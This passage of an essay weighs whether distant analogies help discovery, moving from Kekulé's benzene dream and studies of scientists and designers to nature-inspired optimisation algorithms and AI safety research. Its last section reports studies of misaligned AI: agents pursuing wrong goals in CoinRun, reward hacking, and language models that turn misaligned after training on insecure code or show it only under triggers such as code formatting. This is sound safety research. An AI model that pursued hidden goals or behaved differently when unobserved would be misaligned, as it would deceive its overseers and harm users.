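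Dunbar cites historical work that denies the snake any role in the discovery, including a 1984 article by John Wotiz and Rudofsky. Ball (2015), in *chemistry in soft focus*, reports Wotiz's theory that Kekulé might have told the story because he would not have to cite sources for a dream. Kekulé could have cited several earlier authors. Auguste Laurent published a hexagonal symbol for a related compound in 1854, Archibald Couper proposed two ring-shaped molecules in 1858, and Josef Loschmidt used a large circle in 1861 to stand for the unknown core of benzene compounds. In the speech in which he told the snake story, Kekulé also described an earlier dream, on a London omnibus, about atoms joining into chains. Mike Sutton, writing in Chemistry World, reports that critics suspect Kekulé embellished or invented that dream to strengthen his claim to have been first.

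Other historians believe him. Alan Rocke, in *It Began with a Daydream*, argues that Kekulé had no motive to lie, because by 1890 nobody had challenged his priority on benzene, including Couper and Loschmidt, who had drawn rings earlier but offered no evidence for them. Kekulé was a frail old man speaking solemnly to his peers, who took the story seriously. According to the Linda Hall Library's *August Kekulé*, most historians see no reason to doubt that he had the dream. Rocke concedes that nobody can know whether Kekulé remembered it accurately. Kekulé told the story about 28 years later, and Dunbar's researcher had lost track of his own reasoning within a week, though a vivid dream is easier to remember than a remark at a meeting.

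Even if the dream happened just as Kekulé described it, it supplied only a candidate structure. Rocke notes that a chemist could draw more than 200 structures with benzene's formula, and that the hard part was defending any one of them. In 1862 the evidence was against a ring, because chemists thought they had found two forms of benzene. Research in 1863 and 1864 showed that this was a mistake. Chemists now found only one form of benzene, and only one form of each compound in which something else replaces a single hydrogen atom. When two hydrogens are replaced, there are generally three forms. A symmetrical six-membered ring explains this pattern, since the two replacements can be on neighboring carbons, separated by one carbon, or on opposite sides. Kekulé seems to have drafted his theory in 1864, after most of this evidence had come in.

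It is also unclear whether the snake gave Kekulé the idea of a ring. In his account the snakes are rows of atoms, and he had been picturing carbon atoms in chains for years. He may have thought of a chain closing on itself and called it a snake because it looked like one. Even if the snake did give him the idea, it would not support the case for false analogies, because the feature he carried over to benzene was correct: its carbon atoms do form a ring.

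### Do distant sources lead to better ideas?

Dunbar's counts show that his scientists seldom used distant analogies, but not whether such analogies work well when people do use them. Design researchers have tested this more directly. Chan, Dow and Schunn (2014), in *Do the best design ideas (really) come from conceptually distant sources*, studied OpenIDEO, a website where volunteers and professionals propose solutions to social problems such as discarded electronics. Contributors first post "inspirations", which include case studies and solutions to similar problems. They then post concepts of about 150 words each, with a prompt to cite whatever inspired them. Because they cite their sources when they post, the record depends much less on memory than Kekulé's speech did.

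Across 12 challenges, contributors posted 2,341 concepts, of which 707 cited at least one inspiration. A panel of designers and experts on the problem shortlisted the concepts it judged most creative, considering both novelty and likely usefulness. It chose 16 per cent of the concepts that cited an inspiration and 8 per cent of those that did not.

To measure distance, Chan and colleagues used a program that groups words that tend to occur together into topics. The program described every text as a mixture of 400 topics, and an inspiration counted as distant if its mixture differed greatly from that of the challenge. For the electronics challenge, an earlier recycling scheme was near, and an observation about how people become emotionally attached to possessions was far. Five people also rated the distance of 199 inspirations. The program's scores correlated with their average rating at 0.51,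 slightly higher than the correlation between the two raters who agreed most.

Concepts with more distant sources were less likely to be shortlisted. The comparison controlled for the author, the challenge, the number of comments a concept had received and the number of shortlisted concepts it built on. For each standard deviation increase in the average distance of a concept's sources, the log-odds of making the shortlist fell by 0.40 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.09 to 0.71). This cuts the odds by about a third, which would lower a 16 per cent chance to about 11 per cent. When Chan and colleagues looked only at each concept's most distant source, the log-odds fell by 0.33 (interval 0.06 to 0.60). The size of the effect is quite uncertain, but its direction was the same in all 12 challenges. Concepts with distant sources did about as well as concepts that cited no sources.

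This study was observational, and contributors chose their own sources. Someone with a weak idea may have turned to distant sources because closer ones weren't helping. The result also covers only sources that contributors were aware of and chose to cite. In earlier experiments, researchers assigned the sources. Some of these experiments found an advantage for distant sources, some found none, and one found that distant sources made ideas less novel and lower in quality. Most had about a dozen people or fewer in each group, and the four larger ones split evenly.

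Chan and Schunn (2014), in *The Impact of Analogies on Creative Concept Generation*, analysed two brainstorming meetings, just over three hours in all, at which a professional design team of ten worked on a hand-held thermal printer for children. The team made 144 analogies, 84 per cent of them distant.

Chan and Schunn found that the team's ideas differed less from the idea before them when they closely followed a distant analogy. Theorists of creativity have often supposed the opposite, that a distant analogy lets people leap to an idea unlike anything they have considered so far. Two engineering students rated how much the ideas differed in the way they worked, on a scale from 1 to 5. The difference averaged 2.6 points for ideas that closely followed a distant analogy and 3.3 for other ideas, a gap of half a standard deviation. When Chan and Schunn compared each idea with the previous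 five instead of only the previous one, distant analogies made no measurable difference.

But the odds that someone would propose a new idea roughly doubled in the stretch of conversation that contained a distant analogy (odds ratio 1.99, interval 1.26 to 3.15), and they were nearly as high in the next stretch. In one exchange about protecting the print head when the device was not printing, the designers drew an analogy to the hinged flap on a video cassette and then to a rolling garage door. Both sources are far from printing, but the two ideas are small variations on a retractable cover.

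The share of distant analogies was 84 per cent in this team and 2 per cent in Dunbar's laboratories partly because the studies defined distance differently. Chan and Schunn counted an analogy as near only if its source had to do with printing or producing graphics. Dunbar counted everything in biology as near, so a comparison between a malaria parasite and a clam qualified, as did one between two strands of HIV research. The purpose of the conversation also matters. Kretz and Krawczyk recorded 97 analogies in about seven hours of an economics reading group, and roughly half came from outside economics and related subjects. But the group was discussing published papers, and its analogies mostly gave examples or helped listeners visualize an idea. The researchers saw little sign that the analogies were producing new inferences.

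### Would these studies notice a breakthrough?

None of these researchers tracked which ideas lasted. Dunbar stayed for a year, the website's panel judged unbuilt proposals, and Chan and Schunn did not measure the quality of the team's ideas. A shortlist is a reasonable test of whether experts like an idea, but not of whether an analogy is fruitful, which can take decades to become clear. MacCullagh's ether, for example, looked unfruitful for most of the forty years before FitzGerald found a use for its equations.

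The scientists Dunbar studied were also unusual. He chose their laboratories for their fame, and he attributes the laboratories' productivity partly to a willingness to take on risky problems. The scientists could also search a database for analogies, which few other fields allowed. Dunbar expected his findings to hold elsewhere and reports similar reasoning in biology laboratories at other universities and among doctors, but the economists suggest that the mix of near and distant analogies varies a good deal.

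A defender of distant analogies can reply that the important cases are too rare to turn up in samples like these. If one distant analogy in a thousand transforms a field, it is unlikely to be among the four in Dunbar's recordings. The website offers many more, but its panel shortlisted about one in six of the concepts that cited a source, and distant sources could lower the average quality of ideas while still producing the best one. Chan and colleagues suggest that designers may have to sift through many distant sources to find a few "hidden gems", and some of the successful concepts on the site did come from distant sources. Chan and Schunn discuss a similar possibility, raised by the psychologist Perkins, that the best solution to a problem may be surrounded by unpromising ones, so that people who improve their ideas step by step never reach it. A distant analogy might help them reach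 it, perhaps only once they are stuck. Their study could not test this because they had no direct measure of when the designers were stuck.

The reply is sound but limited, and even on its account nearly all distant analogies fail. It also depends on breakthroughs that distant analogies really caused, and Kekulé's snake is too doubtful to count as one. The laboratories Dunbar observed did make discoveries while he was there, and the one he describes in detail involved only near analogies. However, it was a smaller discovery than Maxwell's, and a single case can't show how larger discoveries come about.

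Some of the appeal of distant analogies may come from a separate finding, noted by Chan and colleagues, that people from outside a field often produce the most creative solutions to its problems. One explanation they offer is that outsiders already understand the distant field, so they waste less time on comparisons that lead nowhere. Another is that outsiders see the problem differently and are less attached to the usual solutions, in which case analogy may have little to do with their success. Either way, a physicist who moves into biology is in a different position from a biologist who borrows an image from physics.

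Dunbar also considered the objection that scientists use distant analogies in the early days of a field, when it has little knowledge of its own. He answered that his scientists were developing entirely new concepts in unexplored areas and still used hardly any. This answer is only partly convincing, because although their questions were new, they had established methods and many well-studied organisms, and could soon test by experiment whether a comparison held.

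## Optimisation algorithms modelled on nature

Computer science offers a far larger sample of distant analogies than the four in Dunbar's recordings. Since the 1960s, researchers have modelled search procedures on evolution, cooling metal, ants, wolves, musicians and zombies. Almost all of these analogies liken a mathematical procedure to something in nature or society.

A *metaheuristic* is a general procedure for finding good solutions to hard optimisation problems, and it needs only small changes to suit a new problem. One such problem is finding a short route for a delivery van with 20 stops, which can be visited in about 2.4 billion billion different orders. Exact methods can find the best answer to some problems of this kind, but not to the largest and messiest ones. A metaheuristic aims for a good answer that may not be the best.

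The simplest search starts with any route, swaps two stops, and keeps the swap if the route gets shorter. It repeats this until it reaches a *local optimum*, a route that no single swap can shorten, although a much shorter route may exist. Much of the work in designing a metaheuristic is finding ways to escape local optima.

The record of weak analogies is unusually full in this field, because an algorithm modelled on an animal usually gets a name and a published paper, however little it adds. Sceptics also collect them. In 2014, a paper on "cat swarm optimisation" prompted Campelo and Aranha to start an online catalogue of absurd examples, as they explain in *Lessons from the Evolutionary Computation Bestiary*. Inventors of new algorithms often ask to have their work listed, even though the catalogue is openly mocking.

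### Simulated annealing

Metalworkers anneal a metal by heating it and letting it cool slowly, which gives the atoms time to settle into an orderly arrangement with low energy. Fast cooling traps them in one with higher energy. In 1983 Scott Kirkpatrick, Daniel Gelatt and Mario Vecchi turned this process into a method of searching for good solutions to optimisation problems, and Vlado Černý independently developed much the same method. In their analogy, a solution corresponds to an arrangement of atoms, and the quantity being minimised corresponds to energy.

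The program proposes a small random change and always accepts an improvement. If the change makes the solution worse by an amount Δ, the program accepts it with probability

exp(−Δ/*T*)

where *T* is a number called the temperature. Suppose that a change makes a route 2 kilometres longer. At *T* = 10 the program accepts it about 82 per cent of the time, at *T* = 1 about 13.5 per cent, and at *T* = 0.5 about 1.8 per cent. The program starts with a high temperature, so that it can wander out of local optima, and lowers it gradually until it accepts almost nothing but improvements.

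The formula came from physics, where Nicholas Metropolis and colleagues had used it in 1953 to simulate matter at a fixed temperature. If *T* stays constant for long enough, and every change is as likely to be proposed as its reverse, the program visits each solution with a frequency proportional to exp(−cost/*T*). At *T* = 1, it spends about 7 times as long on a given route as on one 2 kilometres longer, and at *T* = 0.5, about 55 times as long. Lowering *T* therefore concentrates the search on the shortest routes.

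The analogy isn't false in the way Maxwell's was, even though a delivery route has no atoms or temperature. Maxwell was describing something that already existed, so he could be wrong about it. The designer of an algorithm can make it follow whatever rule the natural process suggests, but may be wrong to expect that rule to search well. The field's record is therefore better evidence of how often distant analogies are fruitful than of what false pictures of nature can achieve.

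The analogy contributed to this success by supplying the formula, but others might have found the underlying idea without it. A later method called threshold accepting takes any step that worsens the solution by less than a set limit, and uses no probabilities. Lones (2020), in *Mitigating Metaphors*, lists both methods under one general concept, allowing moves to worse solutions. That concept has outlasted the comparison with metal, so simulated annealing counts as fruitful.

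### The grey wolf optimiser without the wolves

Seyedali Mirjalili and colleagues published the grey wolf optimiser in 2014. They described how a pack hunts under a strict hierarchy of alpha, beta, delta and omega wolves, from top to bottom. In the algorithm, the three best solutions found in each round are the alpha, beta and delta, and the rest are omegas.

To see what the wolves added, it helps to start with an older method. James Kennedy and Russell Eberhart introduced particle swarm optimisation in 1995. It moves a group of candidate solutions, or particles, through the space of possible solutions. For a problem with one variable, a particle at position *x* with velocity *v* gets the new velocity

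*v*′ = *wv* + *c*₁*r*₁(*p* − *x*) + *c*₂*r*₂(*l* − *x*)

and moves to *x* + *v*′. Here *p* is the best position the particle itself has found, *l* is the best that its neighbours have found, *r*₁ and *r*₂ are random numbers, and *w*, *c*₁ and *c*₂ are settings. The first term keeps the particle moving as before, and the other two pull it towards good solutions. A 2011 version takes three points, namely the particle's own position, a point towards *p* and a point towards *l*. It averages them and uses a random point around that average to set the new velocity.

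The grey wolf optimiser also averages three points. For each of the three best solutions, at position *g*, it calculates

*s* = *g* − *d*(2*r* − 1)|2*qg* − *x*|

where *r* and *q* are random numbers between 0 and 1, and *d* falls steadily from 2 to 0 during the run. The new position is the average of the three values of *s*. As an invented example, put the three best solutions at 10, 12 and 14 and another solution at 4, and let *r* = 0.75 and *q* = 0.5 each time. When *d* = 1, the three points are 7, 8 and 9, so the solution moves from 4 to 8. When *d* has fallen to 0.2, the same draws take it to 11.2, close to the average of the leaders.

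Camacho-Villalón, Dorigo and Stützle (2022), in *Exposing the grey wolf, moth-flame, whale, firefly, bat, and antlion algorithms*, compared the rules of the grey wolf optimiser and particle swarm optimisation piece by piece. Both methods build three points from known good positions and use their average. The main difference is that every wolf uses the same three leaders, whereas each particle uses its own information, which helps the swarm to explore. The grey wolf optimiser moves a solution directly to the average, but a family of simplified particle swarms from 2008 already did something very similar.

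Wolf behaviour doesn't explain the design either. Mirjalili and colleagues listed seven steps in a hunt, but the algorithm uses only two, encircling and attacking. It also makes the wolves search for other prey, which was not one of the seven steps. The first version of the algorithm tended to get stuck in local optima, so its designers added the random factor *d*(2*r* − 1). This ordinary remedy for a poor search made the method work, and the designers then described it in terms of wolves.

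The same comparison found no new idea in the other five algorithms. Four were forms of particle swarm optimisation, and the antlion algorithm used the methods of evolution strategies, a much older technique that improves solutions by random mutation and selection. The moth algorithm has a particularly unsuitable model, the spiral flight that traps a moth around a lamp. A faithful version of the algorithm also got trapped, so the algorithm's author changed the rule.

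Camacho-Villalón and colleagues chose the six partly because other researchers cited them so often. The grey wolf paper had 8,468 citations by June 2022. Yet these famous cases did badly, which shows that a sterile analogy can be very well remembered in this field. The ratio *a*/*b* may therefore be much closer to 1 here than in the history of physics.

A useful way to test any analogy is to remove its vocabulary, because whatever was fruitful should survive. When FitzGerald translated MacCullagh's ether into Maxwell's terms, he preserved the equations. Campelo and Aranha make the point with Kekulé's story of the snake, which they accept. Chemists kept his ring, but they don't discuss molecules in terms of snake anatomy or study legendary reptiles to find new compounds.

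The test also shows when several analogies express the same idea. Throwing a cuckoo's egg out of a nest and sending out a scout bee both mean generating a new random solution when the search has stalled. Lones found that algorithms based on electric charges, fireflies and gravity all use an inverse-square law to set how strongly solutions attract each other, so a catalogue of analogies counts that one idea three times.

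### Three successes in five hundred

The number of catalogued algorithms has grown quickly. The Bestiary had more than 260 entries by late 2021. Campelo and Aranha also cite a taxonomy by Molina and colleagues that listed as many as 360 in 2020. The taxonomy's 2024 update covers 518. In *Beyond metaphors* (2026), Camacho-Villalón, Stützle and Dorigo put the number of published algorithms of this kind at over 500.

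They also give examples of analogies that led to truly new methods. Besides simulated annealing, they name two:

- Evolutionary algorithms keep a population of solutions, make altered or recombined copies of the better ones, and discard the worst.
- Ant colony optimisation builds routes one stop at a time. Good routes strengthen a numerical trail along their segments, and later routes tend to follow strong trails, much as ants follow scent.

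Three successes in about 500 attempts is a rate of 0.6 per cent. Camacho-Villalón and colleagues offered the three as examples rather than a full list, so the rate by their standard may be higher. The rate also depends heavily on what counts as success.

| What counts as fruitful | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The 2026 article names it as a truly new method | 3 of about 500 | 0.6% |
| The taxonomy treats it as a classical method that others resemble | 6 of 518 | 1.2% |
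| The taxonomy finds it different enough from the classical methods | 239 of 361 | 66% |

The six classical methods in the second row are genetic algorithms (a kind of evolutionary algorithm), simulated annealing, ant colony optimisation, particle swarm optimisation, differential evolution and the artificial bee colony. The third row uses an earlier version of the taxonomy, which classified 122 of 361 algorithms, or 34 per cent, as little more than versions of those six. Particle swarm optimisation alone accounted for 57 of the 122. In the 2024 update, the share of such algorithms is still more than a quarter.

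The 66 per cent is far too generous as a success rate, because an algorithm can differ from its predecessors and still be useless. The 0.6 per cent is also misleading, because many of the inventors were not trying very hard to find a good analogy. Journals rewarded novelty, and basing an algorithm on a new animal was a quick way to supply it. Campelo and Aranha found that the six most frequent names in the Bestiary had each created between six and ten methods, and that at least 40 people had created two or more. They describe a paper whose abstract, in effect, uses the seriousness of Covid-19 to justify a new optimisation algorithm. A rate that includes such work is a poor measure of how well analogies serve someone who needs to solve a problem.

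Most entries also did not get a fair test. Lones notes that nearly all the papers he reviewed report that the new algorithm beat its rivals, which cannot be true of all of them. Inventors often chose weak or outdated competitors, or tuned their own method more carefully. Some compared a mammal-based algorithm only with other mammal-based ones. Anyone who relied on these papers would put the success rate close to 100 per cent. But poor testing also means that a few good methods may be unnoticed among the 500.

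The critics have a stake in which analogies count as fruitful. Marco Dorigo devised ant colony optimisation, one of the three successes that he and his colleagues name, and Thomas Stützle wrote a book on it with him. The critics also recommend replacing analogies with automated design, which Stützle has helped to develop. Their interest matters more for their short list of truly new methods than for their grey wolf analysis, which anyone can check by comparing the equations. Other researchers share their general view. More than 90 signed *Metaphor-based metaheuristics, a call for action* (2021), in which Aranha, Camacho Villalón and colleagues asked journals to reject new metaphor-based algorithms unless the authors use standard terminology, show that the method adds something new and useful, justify the metaphor scientifically and compare the method fairly with the best alternatives.

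### The case for the defence

Lones provides the most useful evidence in defence of these algorithms, although he signed that letter. He set out to give plain, neutral descriptions of the 32 most cited nature-inspired algorithms published since 2000. He concluded that most of them are distinct from earlier algorithms and would probably take different paths through the same problem. Few contain a fundamentally new concept, but particle swarm researchers did not always have the ideas first, and sometimes they and the designers of the newer algorithms explored the same idea at the same time.

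He also considers the random walks in some of these algorithms relatively novel. Cuckoo search, for example, uses many short steps and an occasional very long one, a pattern that biologists have studied in foraging animals. Camacho-Villalón and colleagues, however, class cuckoo search as a variation on evolution strategies, with a component from differential evolution, and say that it offers nothing new. Evolution strategies also change solutions at random, and some versions draw the changes from the same kind of distribution as cuckoo search does. The disagreement is partly about how different a rule must be to count as a new idea.

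Defenders of nature-inspired algorithms often appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. Under this theorem, no optimiser is better than any other when performance is averaged over all possible problems. Defenders infer that the world needs many different optimisers, and Lones sees some value in this, since different methods do suit different problems. Camacho-Villalón and colleagues think the argument misunderstands the theorem. The theorem applies equally to wolf-inspired algorithms, particle swarms and random guessing, so it gives no reason to expect an algorithm modelled on a particular animal to help with the problems people actually have. Vast numbers of the possible problems also have no pattern that any method could exploit.

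Others defend the results rather than the theory. *Nature-Inspired Algorithms in Optimization* (2024) says that some newer algorithms can give very competitive results but that others are less efficient. Lones points out that all 32 algorithms he covers had more than 200 citations by 2019, and a third had more than 1,000. Citations suggest that people use a method, but not that it works better than an older one. Lones attributes part of the use to inexperienced users who assume that the newest method is the best.

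Even some inventors of these algorithms concede part of the criticism. *A Brief Review of Nature-Inspired Algorithms for Optimization* (2013), co-written by Xin-She Yang, who devised the firefly and bat algorithms, acknowledges that some researchers invent algorithms merely to publish. It discourages new "grass, sky, or ocean algorithms".

Inventors usually try to turn everything about an animal's behaviour into one complete algorithm, which mixes any interesting part with arbitrary ones. Lones suggests instead adding only the interesting part to an existing method, where others could test what it contributes. On this view, the low success rate reflects how people have used the analogies as well as the quality of the analogies.

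Analogies can also be compared with other ways of finding algorithms, such as automated design, in which a program tries many combinations of known components and keeps those that perform best. Camacho-Villalón and colleagues report that automated design has been particularly effective at producing leading algorithms, and that large language models can now write competitive ones too. They expect metaphors to contribute only marginally from now on. But they don't count the combinations such a search discards, and some of the components came from the early analogies.

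### Pioneers and imitators

The record suggests that the share of new algorithms that became classical methods fell. In the earlier version of the taxonomy, about 16 of the 361 algorithms date from before 2000, counting evolution strategies by their origin rather than by the later paper cited for them. Five of those 16 (31 per cent) are among the six classical methods. The sixth, the artificial bee colony, is the only one among the roughly 345 later algorithms (0.3 per cent). Meanwhile, the Bestiary records output rising from a few new methods a year between 2000 and 2008 to more than one a month from 2009 to 2013, and about two a month after that.

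Survivorship bias exaggerates the fall in the rate. Researchers compiled these catalogues long after 2000, when many failed methods of the 1970s and 1980s had probably been forgotten but later failures were still easy to find. With a hypothetical 150 early attempts instead of 16, the early rate would be about 3 per cent, still more than ten times the later rate.

Recent algorithms have also had less time to prove useful. But the objection to the grey wolf optimiser is that its rule was already known, and later use would not make it new.

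Part of the decline was predictable, because only the first person to propose accepting worse solutions can get credit for the idea. Lones lists nine general concepts that recur across metaheuristics, and all 32 algorithms he reviews combine the same three: making local improvements, remembering past results and running several searches at once. Once others have taken the obvious ideas, an imitator needs a much better analogy to add anything.

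The slowdown extends beyond analogies. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* (2021) counts 23 new families of algorithms in the 1970s and finds that both discovery and improvement slowed in later decades. Researchers may have used up the easy ideas, made some algorithms as good as possible, or turned their attention to approximate methods. In nature-inspired optimisation, however, researchers claimed more discoveries even as they produced fewer new ideas.

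The natural processes used as models also seem to have got worse. Evolution adapts organisms to their surroundings, cooling metal settles into states of low energy, and ants find short paths to food. Each of these processes does something like optimisation, and physicists had already worked out the mathematics of the cooling. Aranha and colleagues complain that many later algorithms imitate processes that don't optimise anything. The catalogues can't show how much poorer models, exhausted ideas and the pressure to publish each contributed to the decline.

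The pioneers' record is a poor guide to their imitators' prospects. By 2014, the inventor of a new animal-based algorithm could point to the success of algorithms based on evolution, annealing, ants and particle swarms, a more impressive list of precedents than Kirkpatrick had in 1983. But each of those successes had also left one fewer idea to find. The combined success rate of 6 in 361, or 1.7 per cent, understates the pioneers' chances and overstates those of nearly everyone who came later. A researcher in a new field may hope that the early rate applies, but survivorship bias distorts that rate the most.

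## Analogies in AI safety research and what they have led to

AI safety researchers try to prevent capable AI systems from causing serious harm. They often have to think about systems that nobody has built yet, so they draw many analogies from better-known subjects such as biology. Any verdict on these analogies is provisional, because the best-known one is only about a decade old, and physicists took forty years to find a use for MacCullagh's ether.

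Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, collected 55 comparisons in *AI is Like…*, LawAI's 2023 review of metaphors in AI policy debates. They liken AI to a brain, an animal, an alien, a nuclear weapon and "autocomplete on steroids", among other things. The list is incomplete, and some entries, such as "software", are literal descriptions, so 55 is only a rough guide to the number in use.

Maas recorded what each comparison encourages policymakers to notice. Calling AI an evolutionary process, for example, draws attention to unpredictable results and to reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing the task properly. He did not record whether anyone had turned the comparison into an experiment. His closest example of a research outcome came from the Soviet Union in the 1950s, where philosophers rejected the comparison between humans and machines. According to Maas,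 this held back AI as a field and shifted Soviet research towards the management of large systems.

*From tools to thieves* (2025) analyses the metaphors members of the public use for AI to learn how they see it, and Making Science Public's *AI metaphor studies an overview* (2025) describes several competing ways of classifying such metaphors. Nobody seems to have tracked which comparisons led to useful research, so for now the only way to find out is to follow individual cases.

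### From human evolution to a video game

A program trains a neural network by repeatedly adjusting the network's internal numbers to improve its score on a measure called the training objective. Evolution shaped humans in a roughly similar way, by favouring traits that left more copies of an organism's genes. But most people care more about food and love than about spreading their genes, and some decide not to have children. By analogy, a trained AI system might pursue something other than its training objective.

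People had publicly discussed the analogy between evolution and the training of neural networks since at least 2016. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gave it a precise vocabulary. The paper calls the training program the *base optimiser*. If the network it produces also searches for plans that serve some goal, the network is a *mesa-optimiser* ("mesa" is used as the opposite of "meta"). In these terms, evolution is a base optimiser and the human brain is a mesa-optimiser with its own goals.

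In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues wrote that they did not expect the comparison "to live up to intense scrutiny", and that they offered it as an illustration and, to some extent, an existence proof. A single case of one optimiser producing another with different goals shows that this can happen, but not how often it will.

They also gave an invented, non-biological example. Suppose a program is rewarded for reaching a door in a maze, and every door in training is red. The program earns the same reward whether it learns to go to doors or to red things. Researchers could tell which it has learned only by testing it in a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors.

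*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reported the first experiments on goal misgeneralisation. The experiments used reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error from rewards. An agent in an unfamiliar situation may stop acting competently. In goal misgeneralisation, it keeps its skills but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

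Langosco and colleagues ran their main experiment in CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and dodges monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was worth 10 points and was the only way to score. During training it was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers then moved it to random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level.

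This is hard to see from the agent's score, because the agent often bumps into the coin on its way. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later study of the same problem, an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13 per cent of the test levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

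The agent might have learned to head for the wall at the end of each level rather than to run to the right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and went straight through every time. Yet the critic, the part of the program that estimates future reward, gave its highest value to the position just before the wall, so the critic and the part that chooses actions had apparently learned different wrong goals.

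They found similar behaviour in three other games:

| Game | Training | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with cheese | Cheese always in the top right corner | Cheese anywhere | The agent went to the top right corner |
| Maze with coloured objects | Reward for reaching a yellow line | A yellow gem and a red line | The agent usually chose the gem (89% of 102 trials) |
| Keys and chests | Reward for opening chests, with twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | The agent collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

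The failure also became much less common when the coin was in a random place in just 2 per cent of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment and found that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find it anywhere in the level. In CoinRun, at least, learning the wrong goal depended on training data that left the right one ambiguous.

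### Newer results

Researchers have since tried to predict which goals an agent will learn. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 298 agents to reach objects of particular colours and shapes in mazes. They trained some agents on one goal and then another. They then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, many of them unfamiliar.

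They first asked whether the agents' choices were consistent. For a subset of 108 agents, they gave each object a score *s* and assumed that an agent prefers object A to object B with probability

1/(1 + exp(*s*_B − *s*_A))

Scores fitted to some of the pairs correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73 per cent of the other pairs. A goal learned early in training often persisted after the agent had learned a new one. Shape influenced the agents more than colour did, whereas the agent in Langosco and colleagues' work mostly followed colour. The evolution analogy gives reason to think that an agent may learn the wrong goal, but no way to predict which one.

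Brown and Young based their own model on the psychology of how animals learn to associate a signal with a reward. The model uses a few numbers to represent what an agent values and simulates how training changes them. The agents also behaved rather like animals when their second goal shared a feature with their first. They learned to value the new feature much less. Similarly, an animal that already expects food when it sees a light learns little about a sound that accompanies the light.

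Language models can also generalise in unexpected ways. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code and found that the models also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice. This is called *emergent misalignment*, and *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) places it in the same line of research as goal misgeneralisation.

Safety tests can miss misalignment that appears when a prompt resembles the training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained models on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversation. Even when 90 per cent of the mixture was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to standard test questions less than 0.4 per cent of the time. The rate rose to 25 per cent when they asked for answers formatted like computer code. In another experiment, a fifth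 of the training data consisted of poisonous fish recipes and the rest of harmless recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers when the user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

Dubiński and colleagues suggest that the models learn different "personas" for different contexts, which is another analogy. Researchers in the newer studies still ask what a system will do outside its training, but they look for answers in animal learning and personality more than in evolution.

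### Does training resemble evolution?

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, thinks the evolution analogy should carry no weight. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) mainly attacks the prediction that AI abilities will suddenly leap ahead, but also discusses goals.

The analogy treats humans as a system trained by evolution in the ancestral environment and then deployed in the modern one. Pope objects that evolution trains brains only indirectly, by shaping the genes that set up a learning process. Each brain then learns from scratch during its lifetime, guided by rewards such as pleasure and pain. A modern human is therefore a fresh training run on different data, and any difference in behavior between modern people and their ancestors is weak evidence about how one trained system will behave when its surroundings change.

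*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* makes two replies. The first is that fresh training runs are hardly reassuring, because if a system's goals depend so heavily on the details of its training, developers who keep training new models on new data may keep getting different goals. The second is that if human abilities had grown slowly and steadily, and humans had turned out to care mostly about their genetic fitness, we should have lowered our estimate of the risk from AI, so the opposite observations must raise it.

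The second reply is correct about the direction of the evidence but doesn't establish how strong it is. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that AI training tends to produce the wrong goals. Suppose also that human goals would have drifted away from fitness with probability 0.95 if it does and 0.90 if it doesn't. The second figure is high because, as Pope argues, evolution's two-level process makes drift likely anyway. Learning that human goals did drift then raises the probability that AI training tends to produce the wrong goals from 50 to only about 51 per cent. If the second figure were 0.30, the probability would rise to 76 per cent. The dispute is about this second figure, which nobody has a good way to measure.

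The CoinRun result does not depend on whether Pope is right about evolution. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in one environment and tested the same agent in another, which Pope says evolution did not do with humans.

### Did the experiments need the analogy?

The evolution analogy led fairly directly to the experiments. Langosco and colleagues say that Hubinger and colleagues were perhaps among the first to distinguish explicitly between a system whose skills fail in a new setting and one whose goal fails. The cheese maze came from a 2020 proposal by Evan Hubinger, and the keys and chests from a 2019 post by Matthew Barnett about "mesa misalignment". Langosco and colleagues also used evolution to explain why an agent might learn a substitute goal. Food is a simpler and more frequent target than descendants, and keys are likewise easier to get than open chests.

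But other researchers were already close. Work on *distribution shift*, the difference between the data a system learns from and the data it meets later, had shown that neural networks often rely on features that merely accompany the right answer. As part of this work, *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun to test how well agents cope with new levels. The game already put the coin at the far right, so researchers only had to move it.

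The test that worked for the wolf-inspired algorithms, removing the analogy's vocabulary, gives a similar result here. The red-door example can be fully understood without evolution, and it is closer to the experiments than human reproduction is. The most distinctive part of the analogy, an optimiser that produces another optimiser, also remained untested. Langosco and colleagues state that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimisation, and their agents may have learned only a habit of running right.

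As with Maxwell's vortices, the analogy probably explains why these people asked the question when they did. Others would very likely have reached the result without it, though they might have described it as another case of a network taking a shortcut and paid less attention to the danger of a system that remains skilful while pursuing the wrong goal.

### Model organisms

Biologists study fruit flies and mice partly because they are easier to experiment on than people. AI safety researchers use the term *model organism* for an AI model they have given a flaw so they can study it.

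In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built a language model with two ways of behaving, named Alice and Bob. Each multiple-choice question carried a label, A or B. Alice answered the questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and Bob did the reverse. After the first stage of training, the model responded as Alice about half the time and as Bob otherwise.

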